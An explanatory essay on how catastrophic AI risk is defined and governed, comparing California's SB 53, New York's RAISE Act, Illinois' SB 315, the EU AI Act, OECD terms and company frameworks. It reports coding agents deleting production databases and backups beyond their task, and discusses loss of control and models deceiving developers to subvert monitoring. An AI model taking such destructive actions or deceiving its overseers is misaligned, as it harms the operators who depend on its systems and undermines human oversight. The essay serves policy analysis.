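# Catastrophic AI risk in governance: definitions, near-term and long-term framings, and policy tools

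## What a global catastrophe is and how AI could cause one

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts are familiar examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a speculative example in the 2000s but is now a subject of legislation. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, and the European Union's AI Act covers large-scale harm from such models under the term "systemic risk". The legal definitions differ, and the three states' definitions include events far smaller than a global catastrophe.

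### The 2008 definition

The definition goes back to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers as different as supervolcanoes and totalitarian government. Its editors defined the term loosely and gave it a rough scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region escapes it entirely. Bostrom and Cirkovic left the thousandfold range between these figures vague because they saw no need for a precise cut-off. Scholars can work with a vague threshold, but a statute needs a specific number so that companies can tell whether it applies to them.

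Global catastrophes have happened many times, even if the threshold is set at 10 million deaths. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Some of these unfolded over years rather than at a single moment.

Counting deaths and dollars also misses part of what the definition covers. The editors list worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, and it could do serious damage everywhere without killing 10 million people. A later definition, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), requires either several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

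Existential risk is the extreme end of the same scale. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Large numbers of people may survive an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's classes include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an advanced society with irreparable flaws.

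One argument for treating human extinction as a separate category comes from a thought experiment that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between the first two, but Parfit saw a bigger one between the last two, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>, or 100 million lives.

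That arithmetic gives possible future people the same weight as living ones. Many philosophers reject this, and Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that the comparison depends heavily on such disputes. A second reason, which does not depend on them, is that nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so nobody can learn from the first one. Much safety law has developed in response to accidents, and that method is unavailable here.

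Claims about this category also need stronger evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over their future. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not by itself evidence that it could cause any of these. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction, for instance, has to explain why people living in very different circumstances around the world would all fail to adapt.

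### The AI systems in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such a model by running enormous numbers of examples through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and the US state laws use it to define frontier models.

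Some definitions of frontier AI don't use a compute threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers in Beijing with contributors from Chinese companies and foreign universities, defines frontier AI by what it can do. One argument for this approach is that a threshold based on training compute can miss some improvements in capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from computing power used while a model works on an answer. The latter does not add to training compute.

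Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes an active form, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. Experts disagree widely about how likely these severe cases are.

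### Accident, misuse and unintended impact

By 2019, people working on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system causes harm by behaving in a way its developer or user did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when a person deliberately uses a system to cause damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the machine that failed or the person who abused it. They argued that policymakers then concentrate on punishing culprits and writing guidelines for engineers, and miss earlier chances to intervene.

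Their example was the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. On one reading, timetables across Europe interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. States that saw themselves as acting in defence therefore had reason to move first. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can do harm by changing people's incentives.

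Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this structural risk. A plainer name is unintended impact, meaning harm from the widespread ordinary use of AI, without a malfunction or an attacker. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. Better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state would then fear losing its ability to strike back. In a crisis, that fear would give it a reason to escalate early, and the resulting war might not involve AI at all.

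One way to tell the categories apart is to consider whether the harm would still have happened if one person had acted differently. Accident or misuse describes the harm well if a more careful engineer would have avoided it or stopping a criminal would have prevented it. If the danger would have stayed much the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that the steepness of the slope may matter more in an avalanche than whatever set the snow moving.

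The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the field in nearly the same way, into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, though its use of "systemic" differs from the EU's. The World Internet Conference instead places "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" in a category beside misuse and critical-system risks, and ties it mainly to loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This mixes severity with cause, so a pandemic that someone started with AI help would belong in both that category and misuse. Loss of control is similarly ambiguous. A system may escape control by accident or on someone's instructions, or a society may let control lapse, so loss of control is better understood as an outcome than as a fourth route to catastrophe.

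### An agent that damages infrastructure

Small accidents of this kind have already happened with AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a computer with little human supervision. In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

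Amazon had a similar case the previous December. Engineers let the company's agent Kiro change a live system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, which relays the account of four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, as the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) notes. Both explanations could be true, since a person can give an agent too much permission and the agent can then use it badly.

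A catastrophe would need a longer chain of events. For example, operators of power grids, payment networks and cloud platforms might give AI agents standing permission to repair live systems. One agent misreads a fault and makes it worse before anyone can step in, and agents elsewhere built on the same model make the same mistake. Hospitals and waterworks lose power. The backups fail along with the systems they protect, and the staff who once ran those systems by hand have left, so the outage lasts for weeks across several continents.

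The first step is already a business proposal. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software-reliability blogger Hochstein discusses a call for agents to respond first when live systems fail, leaving humans only the problems the agents cannot solve. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with the most complex software ever built. On the spread of errors, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same base model may fail together, but it found little evidence from deployed systems. The last steps are conjecture. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists transport and energy failures among its classes of AI catastrophe and treats the distribution of losses in each as unknown. A 30-hour outage at one firm provides little information about that distribution.

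### A group that gets help with a pathogen

In the misuse chain, people who want to kill on a large scale but lack the skill use a general-purpose AI model to learn the science and plan an attack. They use a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data, to design a more harmful variant of a known organism. They then obtain materials and equipment, overcome laboratory failures with the general-purpose model's help, and release the pathogen, which spreads before health authorities recognise it.

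Some of these steps have experimental support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and that researchers had used a biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, though one that infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. There is less evidence on the whole chain of steps. Earlier studies comparing people who had AI help with people who had only the internet found little or no effect, while a later one found that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Sceptics point out that a novice still has to acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

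The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States illustrate those obstacles. The perpetrator had expert knowledge and a sophisticated laboratory, Chin notes, and the attack killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax does not readily pass from person to person, however. A contagious pathogen spreads on its own, so this chain needs less luck to reach the 10 million mark than the infrastructure chain does. The difficult part is the early laboratory work.

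### A society that cannot correct its systems

In the third chain, each decision is reasonable. A bank hands lending to an AI system because its competitors have done so and cut their costs. Suppliers, insurers and ministries follow. The employees who understood the old procedures retire, and the systems increasingly deal with one another, faster than anyone can follow. When the results turn bad, everyone can see it, but an institution that switches off its systems while others keep theirs running will fail. Armed forces face the same pressure more strongly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

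Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general sequence, in which authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. This can happen without an acute disaster. They also acknowledge that delegation alone proves little, because people who keep decision rights, alternatives and working institutions can take authority back. The case for this route therefore depends on showing how people would lose these.

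The available evidence concerns the early stages of the chain to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI support after working with it for three months. Chin offers the Flash Crash of May 2010 as a precedent for tight coupling between automated systems. One large sell order set off selling by trading algorithms, and US stock markets lost almost a trillion dollars and rebounded within half an hour. The rebound is important because the chain leads to catastrophe only if the system does not recover.

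A more recent example came in November 2026, when failures hit US air traffic, banks, Microsoft services and an internal network of the National Security Agency. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), bank executives and the agency told Congress that hurried software updates were responsible. AI models had been finding serious security flaws, organisations rushed to fix them before attackers could exploit them, and old systems failed under the volume of changes. By this account, no AI malfunctioned and no attack took place. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, called the failures the first true wave of AI's unintended consequences.

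### How the routes combine

Fear of misuse drove those updates, so this example belongs partly to another route. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is a clearer example of mixed causes. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals, and because their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Early commentary had blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Both better engineering and weaker incentives to cut corners might have helped.

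Larger events could involve longer chains of causes. In Chin's example, a race to develop AI raises tension between states, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. Risks with several causes are hard to classify. Bostrom and Cirkovic sorted risks into natural, unintended and hostile ones, but called the division "often fairly arbitrary". An earthquake is natural, for example, but the death toll depends on where and how people build.

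The routes are most useful to drafters for finding points of intervention. They make poor conditions of liability because a rule that applies only after someone proves a malfunction or hostile intent will miss harm that arises from incentives and will lead to long disputes over cases like Uber's.

### The decisions a rule requires

A rule against AI catastrophes has to settle the following, roughly in this order, because each answer limits the next.

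1. What counts as a catastrophe. The text needs a kind of harm, a size and a causal link to AI that a court can apply. Bostrom and Cirkovic give a warning from a 2007 World Economic Forum survey, which defined chronic disease as a risk so loosely that nobody might be able to tell, even afterwards, whether it had occurred.
2. How the rule relates to the harms AI already causes, which people often set against catastrophe as "near-term" against "long-term". One law may cover both, or separate laws may divide them.
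3. How much risk to accept, given that no one can measure the probability of an event without precedent.
4. Whom to bind, and to what. Developers of frontier models are the usual choice, but they control only some links in the chains above.
5. Who may delay or stop a model, at what point and on what evidence.
6. What protects people if prevention fails, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to keeping a power grid that people can still run by hand.

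## Defining the catastrophe: how much harm, from what kind of event

A legal definition of catastrophe has to serve developers, who decide in advance which dangers to assess, and regulators and courts, who decide afterwards whether an event falls under the rule. The main American definition comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same wording. The European Union, the OECD and the AI companies define severe harm in other ways, and most of them set no numerical threshold.

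### California's definition, clause by clause

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has five elements, and all of them must be present.

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would contribute materially to the harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage or loss above 1 billion dollars.
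4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

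The first element makes this a definition of a risk rather than an event, so a developer has to judge in advance whether the harm could happen and whether the chance is large enough to matter. The Act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no probability threshold. A danger that nobody could have anticipated falls outside the definition, however large it turns out to be. Remote possibilities presumably fall outside too, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic would count as remote.

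The second element ties the harm to the developer. "Storage" matters because thieves could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from the developer's servers. "Use" covers work inside the company before release, since the Act reserves "deploy" for making a model available to others. A material contribution need not be the sole or main cause of the harm. A terrorist who releases a pathogen directly causes the deaths, but a developer whose model supplied expert help may still have contributed materially. Courts will have to decide how large a contribution must be.

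The casualty threshold of "more than 50" counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets it. The opening summary of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, which would be much harder to meet.

The Act counts both tangible and intangible property, which plausibly includes destroyed data and stolen trade secrets as well as buildings. It does not count a fall in the value of equity, so a billion-dollar drop in the value of a company's shares is not a catastrophe by itself. It is less clear whether income lost by a bank that cannot trade during an outage would count, because the Act covers only damage to property or its loss. An earlier draft used the phrase "damage to rights in money or property",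 which would have covered purely financial losses more readily.

California's casualty and damage figures are both far below the scale of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered even about 200 times as many casualties, or 10 times as much damage, too small to qualify.

The fourth element, the single incident, excludes cumulative harm from many small events. The Act does not define "incident", so a cyberattack that spreads through several countries over a month might be one incident or several. The Assembly committee applied the requirement to both casualties and property damage, listing both and then stating that "such harm must arise from a single incident". The Act itself is slightly unclear, because "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the property clause and might seem to qualify only that. The committee's reading is more sensible, because otherwise the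 list of model behaviours would apply to property damage but not to deaths.

The fifth element narrows the definition more than the numbers do. Its second item requires conduct with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack does not qualify under that item, whatever the damage. The legislature's findings in the Act list AI-enabled hacking as a concern, but the definition covers only hacking that a model does largely by itself. The comparison with human crime is also awkward, because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind and the Act does not specify what the imagined human intended.

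Of the routes to catastrophe, the weapons item describes misuse, and the other two mostly describe accidents, although a person could also set a model loose deliberately. None of the three items mentions unintended impact, although the Assembly committee's analysis described such risks, including labour market disruption and the failure of hospitals and banks that depend on the same few models.

#### The exclusions

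The Act removes four things from the definition:

- risks from information that a model outputs, if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for general use);
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially;
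- losses in the value of equity.

The combined-software exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion for publicly available information has more effect. Without it, a developer might have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating a textbook. This exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk, which the governor's expert working group had recommended as the basis for policy. On this view, the relevant danger is what AI adds to the risks society already accepted from earlier technology such as search engines. The information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model's instructions by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

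The exclusion covers information, but a model can do more than pass it on. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to material on deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine such material and guide the person through manufacture. A developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because each fact was already public. The better reading of "substantially similar form" is that scattered facts are not similar to a worked-out plan, but no definition in the Act confirms this.

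#### Two neighbouring definitions in the same Act

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of "catastrophic risk", which replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. The definition still covers only frontier developers. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models may therefore be protected, even though the company's published safety framework need not cover that model.

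The Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it divides into four kinds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second is unauthorised access to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the third is loss of control that causes either. These two require far less harm than the first, since one victim is enough. The fourth requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

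### Conditions on the harm, or alternatives to it

Published summaries of SB 53 disagree about how the three behaviours relate to the casualty and damage figures. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, puts them in one list joined by "or", so a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to 50 or more casualties or 1 billion dollars in damage, help with a weapon, commit crimes unsupervised, or evade control. Gluck, an analyst at the same organisation, reproduces the statute's structure in a table in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, but comments that the definition "also" includes additional model behaviours.

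If the behaviours were alternatives, a model that slipped out of its developer's control for an hour and harmed nobody would fall within the definition. The text rules this out. The harm must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The behaviours describe the incident, and the incident has to produce the harm. They are conditions. In logical form, the definition reads:

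(more than 50 casualties **or** more than 1 billion dollars) **and** a single incident **and** (weapon help **or** unsupervised crime or cyberattack **or** evasion of control)

The drafting history confirms that the list did not become a set of alternatives when the drafters moved it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July describes a version in which the list separately defined a "dangerous capability", and the harm had to come from events "involving a dangerous capability". By September the drafters had moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, as the committee's later analysis explains.

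The definition of a critical safety incident also suggests that evading control is not a catastrophic risk in its own right. It lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury separately from harm caused by a catastrophic risk. If evading control were itself such a risk, the item on harm would already cover those deaths, and the separate entry would add very little.

If loss of control and the harm threshold were alternatives, developers would have to treat every foreseeable loss of control as catastrophic. Under the actual text, they can conclude that a model might evade control and still report no catastrophic risk, if they judge that the result could not foreseeably reach 51 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The finding therefore depends heavily on the developer's own estimate of what an escaped model could do.

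### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous criminal conduct.

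The policy database AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains a later version of the bill, in which "critical harm" replaced hazardous capability. The term covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". The threshold for human harm was still "mass casualties", with no number given, and the $500 million damage threshold rose with inflation. The definition could include a "series of cyberattacks", or a case in which a model only gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. It also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

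Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 as enacted sets a casualty number, has no inflation adjustment, covers one incident instead of a series, and has no catch-all. SB 1047's catch-all would have required developers to decide what else might be as grave as a mass-casualty attack.

The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" but defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come about through a weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill did not list evasion of control separately or require the harm to come from a single incident.

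SB 53 stood at more than 100 people in July 2025. The differences between that draft and the enacted text run in both directions:

- The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 to more than 50, which widened the definition.
- "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" became "single incident", which narrowed it. A year-long fraud by one model could have been a single course of conduct.
- "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" became a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This removed attacks in which a model only helps.
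- "Limited human intervention" in crimes became no meaningful oversight, and a list of four crimes replaced the general category of serious or violent felonies.
- The exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity losses came in.

The committee's September analysis presents the narrower definitions and new exclusions as responses to the bill's opponents, but its list of changes does not explain the lower casualty figure. The changes to the incident and the behaviours probably matter more than that figure, which alone would make the final law stricter.

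#### The "probable consequence" test

New York's original bill contained a causation rule that the final law lacks. It applied when another person inflicted the harm, for example by using a model to make a weapon. The developer's activities then counted as a cause only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Gluck describes the first two conditions as requirements for harm in general, but the bill's text applied them only to harm by an intervening human, not to harm by a model acting by itself.

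For misuse, though, the test could have determined whether the law applied. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that one of them may try to build a weapon, but a successful attack is not a "probable" consequence of releasing the model in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, the law would have excluded some of the rare, extreme misuse it was meant to cover, although a court might have read the test more loosely. California's formula of a foreseeable and material risk of material contribution avoids this problem, but it gives developers less protection when a criminal makes the final decision to cause harm.

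#### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and adopted California's definition. "Critical harm" became "catastrophic risk", a change that the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) follows through the safety documents that companies must publish. The casualty figure, single-incident requirement, three behaviours and exclusions all match California's. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

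Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version the state Senate sent to the House, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same elements and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two and describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

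The shared wording lets a company assess a model once for all three states. But none of the three texts defines "incident", "material" or "serious injury", and a ruling in one state would not bind the courts of the others.

### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets no numerical threshold for harm. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or can reasonably be expected to damage, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and services that other companies build on a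 model.

This definition covers much that California leaves out. Harm to fundamental rights or to society counts even if no one dies and no property is damaged. The definition doesn't require a single event, so harm that spreads gradually across a value chain, through thousands of small failures, can also count. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose but create no duties, mention disinformation and harmful bias as well as weapons and loss of control. They also give a loose sense of scale with the example of a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community.

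A provider that has only this definition would struggle to know what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that helps providers show compliance, narrows the task. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter have to assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
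- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three overlap with California's list, though the cyber entry is broader because it includes attacks that humans plan and direct with a model's help. Manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, considering features such as how fast the harm occurs, whether it tends to cascade and how hard it would be to reverse. A risk can qualify without having all of these features.

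The Act's other term, "serious incident", describes an event that has happened. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, so a serious incident can be far smaller in scale than a systemic risk. Drafters who borrow the EU's terms should therefore not assume that a serious incident is a systemic risk that has materialised.

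### The OECD's ladder

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes terms for increasingly severe events. It is non-binding guidance for governments.

An **AI hazard** is an event, or a series of events, that could plausibly lead to an incident. An **AI incident** is one that has led to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or similar legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A **serious AI incident**, defined in language close to the EU's, involves death or a serious form of those harms. An **AI disaster** is a serious AI incident after which a community or a whole society cannot function normally and may struggle or fail to cope without outside help.

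The top step measures harm relative to the resources of the people affected. Losing electricity for a week might be a disaster for an island with one hospital but an expensive nuisance for a large country with reserves. A fixed number does not reflect this difference. The effects of a disaster may be immediate and local or widespread and long-lasting, so an AI disaster can be much smaller than a global catastrophe. This test would be difficult to use in a statute because a developer in San Francisco cannot easily know how well each community that uses its model would cope.

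The ladder's main advantage is that it covers near misses, small harms and disasters with one set of terms, so a regulator can count hazards and incidents and look for patterns before a disaster occurs. SB 53 does something similar with its category of critical safety incidents, but that category covers only a few kinds of event.

### Severity tests in company frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks contain their own definitions of catastrophe. Companies can change these at will, so a regulator who relies on one should cite the framework's version and date.

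The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the casualty threshold is about 40 times California's and the monetary threshold is 200 times California's. "Economic damage" is also broader than property damage. Severity is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide whether to track a capability closely. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable".

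Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, is meant to prevent outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It describes catastrophic harm as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gives no numerical threshold.

"Net new" is the companies' version of marginal risk. An outcome qualifies only if people could not bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools. The result depends on what counts as an existing tool. If last year's AI models count, each new model adds only a little, and these small additions can build up to a great danger that is not attributable to any one model. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it does not count other foundation models as public sources of information.

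Under the last criterion, harm qualifies if people feel it immediately or if no feasible measure could remedy it. Slow harm therefore qualifies only if it cannot be remedied. The reasoning is that society can respond to gradual, reversible harm as it appears, so a developer's precautions before release matter most when no such response is possible. But someone has to predict whether a remedy will be available. A society that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems may believe for years that it could take them back, and by the time anyone knows that it cannot, it is too late for a pre-release test to help.

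A company cannot substitute these criteria for the legal ones in the three states. An attack with 300 casualties would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm but could meet SB 53's. The framework the law requires must address risks as the law defines them.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Scale | Type of harm | Single event or cumulative | Cause required | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
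| SB 1047, "critical harm" (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number; 500 million dollars for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | Death, injury, damage; other grave harms of comparable severity | Includes a series of cyberattacks | Model causes or materially enables the harm | Public information; other software without material contribution; harm unconnected with the developer's conduct |
| Original RAISE Act, "critical harm" (2025, replaced) | 100 or more people; at least 1 billion dollars | Death, serious injury, damage to rights in money or property | No single-incident rule | Developer causes or materially enables the harm, by weapon or autonomous crime; stricter test if a human intervenes | None listed in the definition |
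| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people; more than 1 billion dollars | Death, serious injury, property damage or loss | Single incident | Material contribution, with one of three model behaviours | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software without material contribution; equity losses |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market, no number | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | Either | Risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities | Risks that do not spread at scale |
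| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to health is enough | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | An incident or malfunction | Direct or indirect result | None listed in the definition |
| OECD, "AI disaster" | May test or exceed a community's ability to cope | As for a serious incident, with social disruption | Either; effects may last | Direct or indirect result of AI development, use or malfunction | None listed in the definition |
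| OpenAI, "severe harm" (April 2025) | Thousands of people; hundreds of billions of dollars | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Either, if instantaneous or irremediable | Plausible and net new | Risks that fail any of the five tracking criteria |
| Meta, catastrophic outcome (February 2025) | Large-scale and devastating, no number | Not limited by type | Either, if instantaneous or irremediable | Plausible causal pathway; net new | Outcomes already possible with existing tools |

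All of these cover events much less severe than those in the federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which concerns harm to human civilisation on a global scale.

### A number or a qualitative test

The best argument for a numerical threshold is certainty. After an event, investigators can count casualties and estimate damage, and two courts with the same facts should usually agree on whether it was a catastrophe. A threshold also keeps the law narrow, because a regulator can't classify a lesser harm, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice to a thousand customers, as a catastrophe. Narrow scope probably made SB 53 easier to pass than SB 1047, although SB 53 also dropped many of the earlier bill's duties.

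Much of that certainty disappears when a developer applies the definition before any harm has occurred. Nobody can say whether a future attack with a model's help would injure 40 people or 400, so the assessment depends on the qualitative terms "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute". SB 53 suggests a standard for judging the definition. Under the Act, when California's Department of Technology reviews who counts as a frontier developer, the department must consider whether people can determine the answer early, whether the determination is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. The compute threshold meets these criteria reasonably well, but the casualty threshold meets them only after the harm has occurred.

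A low threshold is also justified in a law motivated by fear of something much larger. No prosecutor would be in a position to enforce a threshold of 10 million deaths, and an attack with 60 victims could reveal the same failure of safeguards that would allow a far worse one. But the name is misleading, because readers who see that a company has assessed "catastrophic risk" under state law may assume that it has considered the collapse of civilisation, when the law requires attention to events on the scale of a serious train crash.

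Qualitative tests cover more kinds of harm than numerical thresholds. A casualty or damage threshold would not capture a worldwide tyranny, but the EU's reference to fundamental rights and society as a whole could. Qualitative tests also adapt more easily, because the standard for "high-impact capabilities" changes with the most advanced models, and the result of the OECD's test of whether a community can cope changes as communities become stronger or more dependent on AI.

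A broad qualitative phrase such as "significant impact" leaves providers to guess what a regulator will demand, and they may guess in their own favour. Heavy penalties for guessing wrong would also be hard to defend as fair. The EU kept the open definition in the law and listed specific risks in a code that is easier to revise. SB 1047 instead listed fixed harms, followed by a catch-all that a court could interpret by comparison with them. Both approaches are more workable than a broad phrase alone.

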